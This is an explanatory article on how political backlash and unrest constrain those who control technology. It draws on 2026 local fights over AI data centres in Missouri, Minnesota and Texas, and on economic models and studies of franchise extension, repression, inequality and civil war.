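# Political backlash and unrest as limits on those who control advanced technology

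## How can public anger limit those who control a powerful technology?

People who do not control a technology can restrain those who do through political backlash and unrest. Backlash is organised opposition with concrete demands, unlike the worry or dislike that people report to pollsters. Unrest is collective action outside elections and courts, such as mass protest, political strikes, riots, sabotage and revolt. Both can work because nobody runs a powerful technology alone. The owner of a railway, a reactor or an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs customers, workers, officials who sign permits, and police and soldiers who keep order. In the United States in 2026, much of this conflict is over data centres, which house the computer chips that run AI models.

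E&E News' *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal* describes one such conflict in Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000 people half an hour south of St Louis. CRG, the data-centre arm of the construction company Clayco, wants to develop a $6 billion site on about 360 acres in Festus. The timeline in Leader Publications' *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project* shows that the city council voted unanimously in October and November 2025 to adopt rules for data centres, annex land that interested CRG and rezone the site for industry. In February 2026, opponents submitted 1,400 signatures for a public vote on a ten-year ban, and city officials replied that Festus had never adopted a procedure for such votes. On 30 March the council approved a development agreement with CRG by six votes to two, in front of a hostile crowd in the high school gym.

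Eight days later half the council stood for re-election, and all four incumbents lost. None won more than 35% of the vote, according to Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*. One of the four, Brian Wehner, had voted against the March agreement but had supported the earlier steps, as KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026) reported.

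### Festus after the election

After another council member resigned in April, four of the remaining seven were newcomers who had campaigned against the project. This gave opponents a majority, but they did not vote together in their first big test. Residents had gathered signatures for a recall vote on whether to remove the mayor and the three remaining members who had backed CRG, and the county clerk had certified the petitions. On 8 June the council refused to put any of them on the ballot. Leader Publications' *Festus City Council derails recalls* reports that one newcomer, Allen McCarthy, sided with the three members facing recall, two of whom were voting on their own recall, and that the mayor broke a tie on the remaining petition. The city's lawyer had advised that Missouri law requires a recall petition to allege misconduct in office, and that a complaint about poor transparency does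 not meet that standard.

The council has since moved the project along. Carbery (2026) reported in *Festus approves more data center-related annexations* that a majority annexed more land for it on 24 August. If all seven members attended, that majority needed at least one newcomer. Carbery reported in *Rosy budget contingent on data center development* that on 28 September the council authorised an agreement to begin improving the water system for the project and passed a 2027 budget whose projected surplus depends on the data centre going ahead.

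In mid-June CRG had filed no plans or permit requests and had named no company to operate the site. A residents' lawsuit against the rezoning and the agreement was also still pending in late October, when the court had scheduled a hearing on summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, according to Leader Publications' *Data center summary judgment hearing set* (2026). The project could still fail, but so far the voters of Festus have not stopped it by winning the election. The council had signed the agreement before the vote, and a contract does not lapse when the people who approved it lose their seats. New council members also inherit a budget that counts on the project's revenue, which Mayor Sam Richards put at $1.3 billion over 25 years in a public statement cited in Thubron's *Missouri town ousts half of its city council*.

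Voters in Independence, also in Missouri, went further but achieved no more. In September they recalled John Perkins, a councilman who had approved over $6 billion in tax breaks for a data centre, with 68% in favour. Construction was already under way, according to KCUR's *Independence’s AI data center decision cost another council member his seat* (2026). The recall reached the ballot partly because the petition requirements were easy to meet. Perkins told KSHB (*Independence councilman recalled by voters in his district*, 2026) that a petition needed signatures from only 8% of registered voters and no real cause, whereas Festus organisers needed 25%.

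### Who is in control, and whom they depend on

An elite is the small group that holds decisive political or economic power in a society. In AI it includes the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also includes the owners of chips and data centres, who may be different firms. Nebius, a Dutch company, is building the Independence site, and CRG would develop the Festus site for somebody else to run. Governments are part of the elite too, because they both use AI and protect it. Common Dreams' *Voters in Missouri City Overwhelmingly Vote to Recall Councilman* (2026) reported President Trump's warning that communities which reject data centres will "end up being backwards and poor". His administration has also tried to keep states from passing their own AI rules. But governments don't all take the same position. CBS News'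 *Westlake approves agreement, clearing way for controversial North Texas data center* reported that the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told state regulators in September to halt permits for data centres until they had audited the effect on the electric grid.

The people who lost office in Missouri look rather minor compared with that list. Perkins cuts meat at a supermarket for a living. Voters could vote him out but had no such power over Nebius, so they could put pressure on the company only through him and then through his successors.

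When people have a grievance, some of them mobilise and put pressure on a decision-maker, who then responds. The response may be a concession, in which an elite gives up power or money or changes its plans under pressure, or repression, the use of police, soldiers, courts or surveillance to stop opposition. If neither settles the matter, disorder can follow, and sometimes, as in Festus, the people in charge mostly carry on.

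Public anger can fail to become political action at any stage. Erica Carter, who became a leader of the Festus campaign, told KCUR that she wanted no part in organising at her first meeting, but a presentation by Clayco's chief executive made her angry enough to change her mind (*Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news*, 2026). Most people with a grievance never start organising. In Independence, a Facebook group against the data centre collected more than 100,000 members, roughly the population of the city, but only 1,643 people voted in the recall, 11.5% of those registered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member*. The comparison is a little unfair, since only one district could vote and anyone can join a Facebook group, but it gives some idea of how many people complain without going on to vote.

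### The channels, from mildest to most forceful

Every channel of pressure consists of somebody withdrawing cooperation, and the channels differ in who that is.

Angry customers can refuse to buy or use the technology, which reduces its makers' revenue. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* argues that hostility to AI could slow its adoption, and cites a prospectus in which SpaceX tells investors that "societal concerns or unrest" could harm its AI business. But the people who dislike a product are often not the ones who buy it. The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats* observes that American workplaces and schools are adopting AI tools despite widespread worry. An employee can hardly boycott software that an employer has already paid for.

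Local officials can withhold permission to use land, water or power. Their strongest measure is a data-centre moratorium, a legal halt, usually temporary, on approving or building data centres. Courts can suspend a moratorium, but do not always do so. In November a judge refused to suspend the one in Springfield, Missouri, while a developer's lawsuit against it proceeds, though plaintiffs linked to the same developer had won an injunction against Benton County's moratorium the month before (KSMU, *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*, 2026). Officials can also attach conditions to a permit, but courts can overturn those too. A judge in St Louis struck out a requirement that a $3.1 billion data centre supply some of its own renewable power, because the city board that imposed it had exceeded its authority (KBIA, *Judge throws out some renewable energy requirements*,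 2026).

Voters can remove officials from office, and judges can strike down decisions. Whether a question goes on the ballot can also be disputed. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city of Trenton to hold a vote on banning data centres after the council had rejected the petition for too few signatures (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*). But a Maryland judge kept a Frederick County data-centre zone off the ballot, ruling that the county's charter does not allow a referendum on that kind of ordinance (Berg, 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*).

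Courts tend to decide lawsuits against permits on procedural grounds, and the remedies they grant tend to be procedural too. A judge in Botetourt County, Virginia, halted work connected with a data-centre agreement because the county had broken the state's freedom of information law, but said the county could fix the violation by holding a proper hearing (WVTF, *Judge rules in data center FOIA lawsuit, orders construction halted*, 2026). Residents may get nothing if officials followed the procedure. An Illinois judge dismissed a suit in Sangamon County after finding that the county had run an open process (WLDS, *Sangamon County data center lawsuit dismissed*).

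Strikes put direct pressure on owners by withdrawing labour. Employees of Samsung Electronics, the South Korean chipmaker, threatened to strike for a larger share of the profits from the AI boom. Samsung's revenue equals more than 12% of the country's GDP, according to Axios, and the South Korean stock market rose when the two sides reached a deal. These workers were unionised and made something that AI companies urgently need, which is true of few American workers.

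**Sabotage and violence** remove the ordinary restraint that lets officials and owners live and work without guards. Thubron reports that in spring 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a $500 million data centre, and that a note on his doorstep read "No Data Centers". The target was again a local official. Violence also gives a government its easiest justification for repression.

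In a **revolution**, soldiers, police and civil servants stop obeying the elite, which then loses everything else it controls. The threat of revolution can be enough to extract a concession, even without an attempt, if the excluded could believably overthrow the elite. But the concession may not last, because the elite can break its promise once the pressure has passed (the commitment problem).

This order ranks the channels by force, which is a poor guide to results. The Samsung workers won a deal over profits by making a threat, while construction continued in Independence even after voters removed three officials.

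### Three results that are easy to confuse

When people argue about whether backlash "works", they may have different outcomes in mind. One is that the elite shares power or wealth. The Samsung deal is one example, and Hermantown, Minnesota, is another. Google cut its planned data centre there from four buildings to three and withdrew a request for up to $80 million in tax breaks. The council then approved the project unanimously, as Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote* describes, though lawsuits continue. In Westlake, Texas, the developer agreed to noise limits and a settlement of nearly $2 million with the neighbouring city of Keller, and the town council approved construction the same month.

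Opponents can also delay or redirect the technology. Lawsuits held up the Westlake project for months before it went ahead. Clayco withdrew a plan for a data centre in St Charles, Missouri, in August 2025, and by the end of that year it was pursuing the site in Festus. The people of St Charles got what they wanted, but the industry may have lost only a few months.

The remaining possibility is general disorder, which disrupts everyone's plans, including the protesters'. A wave of riots or the collapse of a government could stop data centre construction even if nobody conceded anything to the protesters. None of these local disputes has come close to causing disorder on that scale.

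The distinction matters because one outcome can make another less likely. Google's concessions in Hermantown probably made approval easier, so a forecaster who counted them as a slowdown would get the direction of their effect wrong. A two-year delay that leaves the same companies in charge also does little for someone who fears that AI will concentrate power.

### Telling cause from coincidence

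Google shrank its project after protests, but it might have done so anyway. Comparing towns that protested with towns that did not doesn't show whether the protests caused the outcome, because the towns also differ in other ways. The protesting ones may be richer, better organised or already close to winning. Social scientists have two standard methods for dealing with this problem, and much of the historical evidence on unrest and reform relies on them.

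In a natural experiment, chance or geography exposes some places to a cause and spares others, so a researcher can compare the two. Election calendars could provide one. Festus voted eight days after its council approved the agreement, on a date that had nothing to do with CRG. Across many towns, some councils will happen to face voters within weeks of such a decision and others only after two years. If the first group reject more projects, fear of the voters is a plausible reason, provided that nobody timed the decisions around elections. Spillovers between towns could also distort the results. If protest in St Charles pushes a project into Festus, a researcher who treats Festus as unaffected will overstate how much protest reduces building overall.

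An instrumental variable is a factor that shifts the supposed cause but affects the outcome in no other way. Rain is the classic example. It keeps people away from a rally, and there is no obvious reason why it should otherwise change how a council votes a month later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rallies on dry days draw 400 people on average and rallies on wet days 200, and that councils later reject 30% of projects in the dry-day towns and 20% in the wet-day towns. The estimated effect of protest is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in attendance:

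(30 − 20) percentage points ÷ (400 − 200) people = 5 percentage points per 100 protesters.

Using rain to estimate the effect of protest attendance removes the influence of each town's grievance, as long as rain is equally likely in angry and contented towns. A researcher can check in the data that rain reduces attendance, but can't directly check that it affects the outcome only through attendance. If the same storm floods the proposed site and the council rejects the project because of the flooding, the researcher will wrongly attribute the flood's effect to the protest. The estimate also covers only the people whom rain keeps at home, so a researcher learns little from it about those who would have come in any weather.

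## Why would a secure elite ever make concessions?

Voters threw out councilmen in Festus and Independence, but most people in nineteenth-century Europe had no vote with which to punish their rulers. The elites of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden still gradually extended the franchise to people much poorer than themselves, and this cost the elites money. In Britain, taxes rose from 8.12% of national product in 1867, when many working men gained the vote, to 18.8% by 1927.

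The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), argue that Western elites extended the vote because they faced a threat of revolution. They also argue, less obviously, that the elites had to give away votes because nobody would have believed a promise of money. Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), calls their approach the standard framework for studying the link between political and economic development. The theory is also drastically simplified, and one of its main results needed a correction.

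### How the model works

In the model, a rich minority holds all the formal power. The poor majority can't vote, but it can sometimes overthrow the rich. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, calls this ability to organise, cause unrest and revolt "de facto" power. Everyone lives on the income from their capital, which includes land, machines and skills. Each period runs in the same order:

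1. Everyone learns whether a revolt is possible. The probability is q in every period, whatever happened in the one before.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the franchise. If it keeps power, it sets a tax on income, and the state pays out the proceeds in equal amounts to rich and poor.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they stay calm and have the vote, they set the tax themselves, because they are the majority.

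A revolution destroys part of the country's capital. The share that survives is μ. The poor divide it among themselves, and the rich get nothing. μ is high when property keeps its value in new hands, as farmland does, and low when the property depends on its owners' skills. A low q means that the poor are rarely organised enough to rise. (Automation could change both numbers.)

Suppose that the poor are a share λ of the population and own h units of capital each, while the average across the whole population is H. If the poor leave things as they are, each keeps h. If they revolt, each gets an equal part of what survives, μH ÷ λ. Revolt therefore pays if

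μH ÷ λ > h, which is the same as μ > λh ÷ H.

The right-hand side is the share of all capital that the poor already own. If they own 40% of it and half would survive a revolution, they gain by revolting even though they destroy half the economy. The more unequal the society, the less the poor have to lose and the more destruction they will accept.

An elite facing this threat can offer the poor transfers funded by a tax. But this offer runs into the commitment problem, because the elite can only deliver this period's transfer and the poor know that it may not pay the next. Courts can enforce a contract such as CRG's with Festus, but they could not have held a ruling class to a tax rate it had promised to a crowd. Extending the franchise avoids the problem because it changes who sets future taxes.

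The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the poor can't make binding promises either. They might offer to compensate the elite for giving up power peacefully, but they would have no reason to pay afterwards. This can prevent a reform that would leave everyone richer.

### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of people are poor and own 0.5 units of capital each, while the other 20% own 3 each. Capital then averages 1 unit per person, and the poor own 40% of it. Each unit earns 1 per period in the market, where the state can tax it, or 0.6 at home, where it can't. If the tax rate exceeded 40%, everyone would move their capital home, so 40% is the highest rate that raises any money. Income next period counts for 90% as much as income now, so a permanent income of 1 per period is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Half of all capital would survive a revolution.

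Without transfers, a poor person earns 0.5 per period, worth 5 in total. After a revolution, each poor person has 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 units of capital, worth 6.25. In a democracy the poor choose the 40% tax, so each of them pays 0.2, receives 0.4 and ends up with 0.7 per period, worth 7.

| Outcome | Value to a poor person | Value to a rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule, no transfers | 5 | 30 |
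| Revolution | 6.25 | 0 |
| Democracy | 7 | 22 |

Revolution beats doing nothing for the poor, and democracy beats revolution for everyone. The rich would prefer to keep power and pay the poor only when a revolt is possible. Whether this works depends on q. If the elite charges the full 40% in every period of threat and nothing in quiet ones, a poor person gets the value of democracy minus the transfers that stop when the threat does. Those transfers are worth 0.2 per period, and all future periods together count nine times as much as the present one, so losing every future transfer would cost 1.8. The poor expect to lose a fraction 1 − q of them. The value of the elite's offer is therefore

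7 − 1.8 × (1 − q),

and it reaches 6.25, the value of revolution, when q is about 0.58.

If q = 0.8, the full tax is worth 6.64 to the poor, which is more than it takes to stop them revolting. The elite can therefore prevent a revolt with a tax of about 30% whenever a threat appears, and a rich person's position is worth 25, compared with 22 in a democracy. If q = 0.3, even the full tax is worth only 5.74 to the poor, and they would rather revolt. The elite can't offer more, because a higher tax would raise no revenue. In the original version of the theory, the elite then gives the poor the vote to avoid losing everything.

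### Why a constant threat brings welfare and a rare one brings votes

The better organised the poor are, the less likely they are to get the vote. When the poor can revolt nearly every year, the elite has to keep paying them, so they can believe its promises of future transfers. If the chance to revolt comes only once in a generation, they can't count on next year's transfer because the threat will have passed, and only a lasting change in who holds power will satisfy them.

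Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany differed from Britain and France. In the late nineteenth century Germany had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement, while Britain and France had no strong socialist parties. Yet Germany's rulers introduced a welfare state and kept control of the government, whereas British and French elites extended the franchise. This fits the model if the threat of revolution was frequent in Germany (a high q) and rare in Britain and France (a low q).

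Germany fits the model less well than it first appears to. All German men over 25 had the right to vote after 1870, while many British men did not. Acemoglu and Robinson discount this because landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. Those are reasonable points, but they suggest that Germany lacked an elected government rather than voting rights, and the model does not distinguish between the two.

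German democracy arrived in 1919, after military defeat and with army units in revolt. The model can accommodate this with a higher μ. In the worked example with q = 0.8, the elite need not concede anything if μ is below 0.4. Transfers are enough at 0.5 but not just above 0.53. Above 0.56, the poor prefer revolution even to democracy, so no concession can prevent it. Concessions therefore prevent revolution only within a fairly narrow range of μ, and an elite that misjudges μ by a few hundredths could concede too little or concede unnecessarily.

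Inequality also raises the threshold for q. If the poor in the example had 0.45 units each and the rich 3.2, the threshold would rise from 0.58 to about 0.77. Acemoglu and Robinson build this into a longer version of the model, in which only the rich can afford to invest. Inequality grows in quiet years until transfers can no longer buy off the next threat. An early transfer can stop this process if it is large enough to let the poor start investing for themselves. They suggest that land reform did this in South Korea, which redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and in Taiwan, which redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both stayed undemocratic for decades afterwards. Land also reduces the commitment problem, since a family that owns its field doesn't depend on the elite to renew the transfer every year.

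### The correction

The original claim that a rare threat brings votes is too strong. Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* in 2018. The correction concerns Proposition 1, the formal statement of the threshold, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), in which Paul Castañeda Dower, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger comment on it.

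The equations in the 2000 paper reveal a problem with the q = 0.3 example, where the elite supposedly extends the franchise at the first threat. If the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat, the elite can pay the full transfer now and delay the vote until then. The poor would accept, because this is worth about 6.66 to them, compared with 6.25 from revolution. The elite also gains by waiting. But it will face the same choice at the next threat and will want to wait again, so the poor were wrong to expect the vote. If they instead expect only transfers, they revolt. Neither always extending the vote nor always paying transfers is therefore stable, and the same is true for any q between about 0.12 and 0.58.

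The example has a stable outcome in this range if both sides act unpredictably. With q = 0.3, the elite grants the vote in response to roughly one threat in four and otherwise pays the full transfer, and the poor revolt after about 6% of transfers. The probability that the poor get the vote falls steadily to zero as q rises to 0.58. Rarer threats therefore still make votes more likely, but the repaired example no longer gives the elite a certain way to avoid revolution, because it may put off reform, pay the transfer and still lose everything.

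The comment treats democratisation as a continuous choice about how much representation to give. In the original model, the elite had to give the vote to all of the poor or to none of them. That fits Britain poorly, because the franchise there widened in stages over nearly a century.

The threshold also depends on how much the two sides take past behavior into account. In the basic model, each side considers only the present situation, so past promises count for nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson show that if the poor can respond to an elite's record, transfers can prevent revolution at somewhat lower values of q, so the commitment problem is less severe but remains.

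### What the model leaves out

In the model, every attempted revolution succeeds, and nobody free-rides by staying safely at home while others take the risks and then sharing the gains. Acemoglu and Robinson justify leaving out free-riding by supposing that revolutionaries can deny a share to anyone who didn't take part. That could work for confiscated land, but not for a lower electricity bill or a cancelled data centre, which benefit everyone nearby whether they helped or not. Turnout was low even in the Independence recall, which was about as safe as political action gets. Acemoglu and Robinson also ignore the coordination problem, in which each person stays at home because he expects the others to.

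The model also assumes that the vote is permanent. Taking back the vote is harder than changing a tax rate, but the paper's own history shows that an elite can do it. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup the following year.

In *Democratization as a cost-saving device*, Angeles (2008) disputes two other assumptions: that threatening a revolution costs nothing, and that the strength of the poor rises and falls at random. People who march or strike lose wages. He argues that European workers grew steadily stronger, citing the rise in left-wing parties' share of the vote from 4.7% in the early 1880s to 33% in the 1940s. He finds it disturbing that in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a permanently powerful working class would never get democracy.

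In Angeles's version the threat of revolution never fades, but the poor bear a cost each period to renew it. Democracy lets them get the same policy by voting, at no cost. They will refuse any temporary concession, however generous, if revolution costs them less than β ÷ (1 − β) times as much as a threat, where β is the weight they put on next period's income. With the β of 0.9 used above, the limit is nine times as much. Well-organised workers can therefore win the vote in this model because they do not want to keep striking for each concession. The model fits a labour movement that grows over decades, while Acemoglu and Robinson's fits a sudden crisis like the one of 1918. Angeles's model fits Germany before 1918 badly, because German workers were the best organised in Europe and still could not remove their government.

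### Adding repression

The basic model's biggest omission is the elite's ability to fight back. In their later book, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) let the elite choose between transfers, democracy and repression by comparing what it would lose under each. Inequality makes revolt more attractive to the poor, but it also makes repression more attractive to the elite, because a poorer majority would vote to take more from the rich. They conclude that democracy is most likely at middling levels of inequality, since few people demand it in very equal societies and the elite prefers repression in very unequal ones.

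Suppose, in the worked example, that repression always works and costs a rich person a fixed share of income in each period of threat. If q = 0.8, the elite can keep the peace with moderate transfers, so it will repress only if that costs less than about 20% of income. If q = 0.3, the alternative to repression is giving up power and paying a heavy tax permanently, so the elite will repress at any cost up to about 72% of income.

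An elite will give the vote to poor people who can seldom revolt only where repression is extremely expensive or unreliable. Elsewhere, it has most reason to repress these people, because it has to do so only occasionally. This undercuts the claim that rare threats of revolt lead elites to extend the vote. Britain and France may have extended the franchise partly because their elites could not trust soldiers to defeat an uprising.

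In *Democratization or Repression?*, a separate paper from 2000, Acemoglu and Robinson give another reason why an elite might choose an extreme. Opponents may read a small concession as weakness and ask for more. An elite that expects this will choose either repression or full democracy. This is hard to reconcile with the other model, in which moderate transfers can keep the peace indefinitely. Which model applies depends on what the poor already know, because they learn nothing new from a concession if they can see how strong the elite is.

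### Other reasons to share power

Elites may have come to believe that denying most people the vote was unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this explanation for women's suffrage in Britain. The suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines but never came close to overthrowing the state, and giving women the vote did little to move money from rich to poor. They reject the explanation for working men because of the timing. Educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine since the early 1800s, so it is hard to see why the same ideas should have persuaded the elite in Sweden and Germany so much later than in Britain and France. The argument is good but not decisive, because ideas can spread slowly and fear may make an elite more open to them.

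Competition within the elite is a more serious rival explanation. Politicians may give people the vote in the hope of winning their support. Historians have argued over whether this explains Britain's Reform Act of 1867, which Gertrude Himmelfarb, in *The Politics of Democracy* (1966), calls perhaps the decisive event in modern English history. In 1866 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped to defeat a Liberal plan to widen the franchise. The Liberal government fell, and Disraeli took office with a minority in parliament. He then passed a more radical measure than the one he had helped to defeat.

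Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was chasing votes. His party lost the next election, and the act increased the electorate by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the rural counties, where the Conservatives were strong. They think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and fought over its terms. But as they admit, a politician can lose an election he was trying to win. A fight over the terms is also still party competition. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, notes that traditional accounts combine party politics, strong personalities and public pressure, and that a financial crisis, hard times and cholera had added to fears of working-class unrest. With so many causes at once, a single case can't settle the argument.

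The main evidence about motives in *Why did the West extend the franchise?* is also weaker than it looks. The paper quotes the prime minister Earl Grey as saying that he wanted the Reform Act of 1832 "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) shows that the quoted passage joins remarks from different occasions, and argues that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping electoral change, not rebellion.

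Elites might hold elections even when citizens pose no threat. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Trebbi, 2015) models rival members of a ruling elite who face no such threat but adopt elections as a better way to share power among themselves, without redistributing anything to citizens. This fits the many countries that hold fierce elections but place few other limits on their rulers, though it doesn't explain why British taxes more than doubled.

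The middle class may have pushed for a wider franchise. Suppose it holds power only some of the time and owns less capital than the average person, so it gains from taxing the rich. It will want poor people to vote if this makes such taxes more likely overall. For example, it might govern 40% of the time under a narrow franchise. Under a broad one, it might govern only 20% of the time, but the poor would govern another 50%, so a government that favours the tax would be in office 70% of the time. Acemoglu and Robinson set out this model but reject it for Britain, where most middle-class politicians feared working-class voters. Lord Elcho, an opponent of reform, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

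The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that as new economic groups such as merchants and manufacturers grow rich, they demand representation because they fear that a state they don't control will seize their wealth. Redistribution to the poor has little to do with it, in their view. Acemoglu and Robinson take rising income inequality to mean that the poor have more to gain from revolt, but for Ansell and Samuels it can mean that a new class has become rich enough to challenge the old one.

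Elites can also extend property rights without any pressure. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) describes an elite that does this because people invest more when nobody can take their property. That elite acts out of self-interest, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but its goal is growth rather than avoiding a revolution. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Treisman questions whether elites choose democracy at all, because he thinks rulers often lose power through their own errors.

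The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites strong evidence that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic slumps and are more likely after large popular mobilisations. This timing supports Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites respond to pressure from below. It doesn't show that elites extend the vote because the poor distrust their promises, since a ruler who panics or miscalculates would also give way after a crisis.

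A study of Russia comes closer to testing the mechanism. In the 1860s the tsarist government created local assemblies and gave peasants more seats in some districts than in others. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) compares the number of seats peasants got in each district with earlier peasant unrest there. A later version of the paper (Castañeda Dower and colleagues, 2017) uses instrumental variables, including how common serfdom had been. Peasants got less representation where unrest had been more frequent. The model implies this odd result, while many other theories don't. But redistribution in the following years did not follow the pattern that the commitment mechanism requires, which casts doubt on Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation for the result.

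## Do inequality and job loss lead to revolt?

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right about what the poor stand to gain from revolt, unequal countries should have more revolts, unless their rulers keep buying people off. Researchers have looked for this pattern since at least the 1960s, and their findings depend heavily on what they count as revolt and whose incomes they compare.

Alesina and Perotti (1996), in *Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment*, studied 71 countries between 1960 and 1985, using indices of unrest that included violent and milder events. They estimated two relationships together and found support for both. Inequality fuels discontent, which makes a country less stable, and instability makes the future harder to predict, so people invest less. If they are right, unrest hurts the owners of capital even when it wins no concessions.

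### Why studies of civil war disagree

Fearon and Laitin (2002), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, a draft of an influential 2003 article, studied only civil war, the most extreme kind of unrest. They counted 122 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, each of which killed at least 1,000 people, and asked what made one more likely to start. They detected no effect of income inequality, which they measured with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The inequality data were poor and covered only 108 of their 161 countries, so they claimed only that there appears to be no powerful relationship between inequality and civil war.

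Average income mattered far more. An otherwise typical country had a 17.7% chance of a civil war starting within ten years if its income was $579 per person, in 1985 dollars. The chance was 10.7% at $2,043 and below 1% at $9,466. Fearon and Laitin explain this mainly by the weakness of poor states. Rebels often number only a few hundred or a few thousand, so they can start a war without much popular support if the government can't find them. Nearly every country has angry people, but only some governments can't police their countryside. Poverty may also make it easier to recruit young men as guerrillas, and the data can't really separate the two explanations.

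This well-known study is of limited use for rich countries because, leaving aside colonial wars, only two of the civil wars on its list took place in the West. It supports the view that inequality doesn't push rich countries into civil war, but few people expected that it would. It has no bearing on strikes, riots or lost elections.

Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, argue that the Gini coefficient is the wrong measure of inequality because most rebels fight in the name of a group, and the Gini does not reflect group membership. Suppose a country has two ethnic groups of 50 people, and half of the 100 people earn 1 while the other half earn 3. The Gini is 0.25 however the low earners are divided between the groups. If each group has 25 low earners and 25 high earners, the groups have the same average income. If all the low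 earners belong to one group, that group's average income is half the national average.

Cederman and colleagues laid maps of where ethnic groups live over a map of economic output. They then measured each group's distance from the national average as

[ln(g ÷ G)]²,

where g is the group's output per person and G is the average for the country. The result is zero for a group at the average and rises as a group gets either richer or poorer. They followed groups from 1991 to 2005 and based their main results on those with at least half a million members, among which 42 conflicts began.

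Their estimates imply that a group with half the average output has about 2.3 times the odds of entering a civil war in a given year as a similar group at the average. A group with a third of the average output has about eight times the odds. Exclusion from national government roughly triples the odds on its own, so an excluded group with half the average output has about seven times the odds. Conflicts began in only about 1% of the yearly observations, so these are multiples of a small risk.

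Rich groups also fight more often than average ones, although that estimate is less certain. In Yugoslavia, for example, the Slovenes and Croats lived in the wealthiest regions. This doesn't fit a model in which only the poor have a reason to revolt. Cederman and colleagues think that comparisons between groups produce resentment that leads to violence, but they had no measure of resentment. People in a rich region might instead have calculated that they would do better alone.

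The studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Alesina and Perotti included milder unrest, while Fearon and Laitin counted only wars. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch argue again in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (2014) that the Gini and the usual index of ethnic diversity miss political exclusion. Both measures can miss severe inequality between groups within a country.

If the same holds for job losses, a million lost jobs would be more dangerous in one region, or among people who already think of themselves as a group, than scattered across a country. This extrapolates from ethnic groups to occupations such as miners and programmers. An election upset like the one in Festus would not count in any of the three studies, because nobody there rebelled.

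### When anger rises as life improves

People may judge their lives against what they expected as well as against what others have. In 1970 the political scientist Ted Gurr based a theory of rebellion on the gap between what people expect and what they get, which he called relative deprivation. Someone who earns more than his parents ever did can still be angry that his salary is lower than he expected, while people who have always been poor and expect to stay poor may feel no such gap.

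Alexis de Tocqueville had made a similar observation about the French Revolution in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). He wrote that a revolution usually overthrows a government that was better than its predecessor, and that a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform. The tendency for frustration to grow faster than conditions improve is now called the Tocqueville effect. He had offered one reason in *Democracy in America* (1840). When everyone is unequal, no single privilege stands out, but as people become more equal, they find the remaining differences harder to bear.

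Rising education can contribute to revolt when jobs don't keep up. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* recounts an example from Samuel Huntington's 1968 book on political order. Literacy in South Korea rose from 22% in 1945 to 88% in 1970, and in 1960 the country's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Students helped bring down the president that year. The political scientist James Davies similarly argued that revolutions come when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal, because people's expectations keep rising after their incomes have stopped.

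The evidence that relative deprivation leads to revolt is very mixed, as Cederman and colleagues acknowledge. The sociologist Charles Tilly objected that every society contains plenty of frustrated people, so frustration can't explain why revolts happen only in some societies. By the end of the 1980s, different researchers had reported that inequality increases conflict, reduces it, does both at different levels, or has no effect.

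The theory is also too easy to apply after the fact. Researchers can attribute a revolt after hard times to deprivation and a revolt after good times to expectations that rose too fast. To test the theory properly, they would need to measure expectations before the revolt and show that they exceeded actual conditions, but few historical sources allow that.

The Tocqueville effect still matters for an elite deciding whether to make a concession, because reform changes what people think they deserve and so leads them to demand more. Acemoglu and Robinson had a different worry, that a small concession would make the elite look weak. An elite could solve that problem by proving that it is strong, but people would still think they deserved more.

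### Turchin's theory

Peter Turchin combines falling living standards and frustrated ambition in a single model, which he developed from the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on revolutions in early modern Europe and Asia. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, compare revolutions to earthquakes because nobody can predict the trigger, such as a police killing, but the pressure builds slowly enough to measure.

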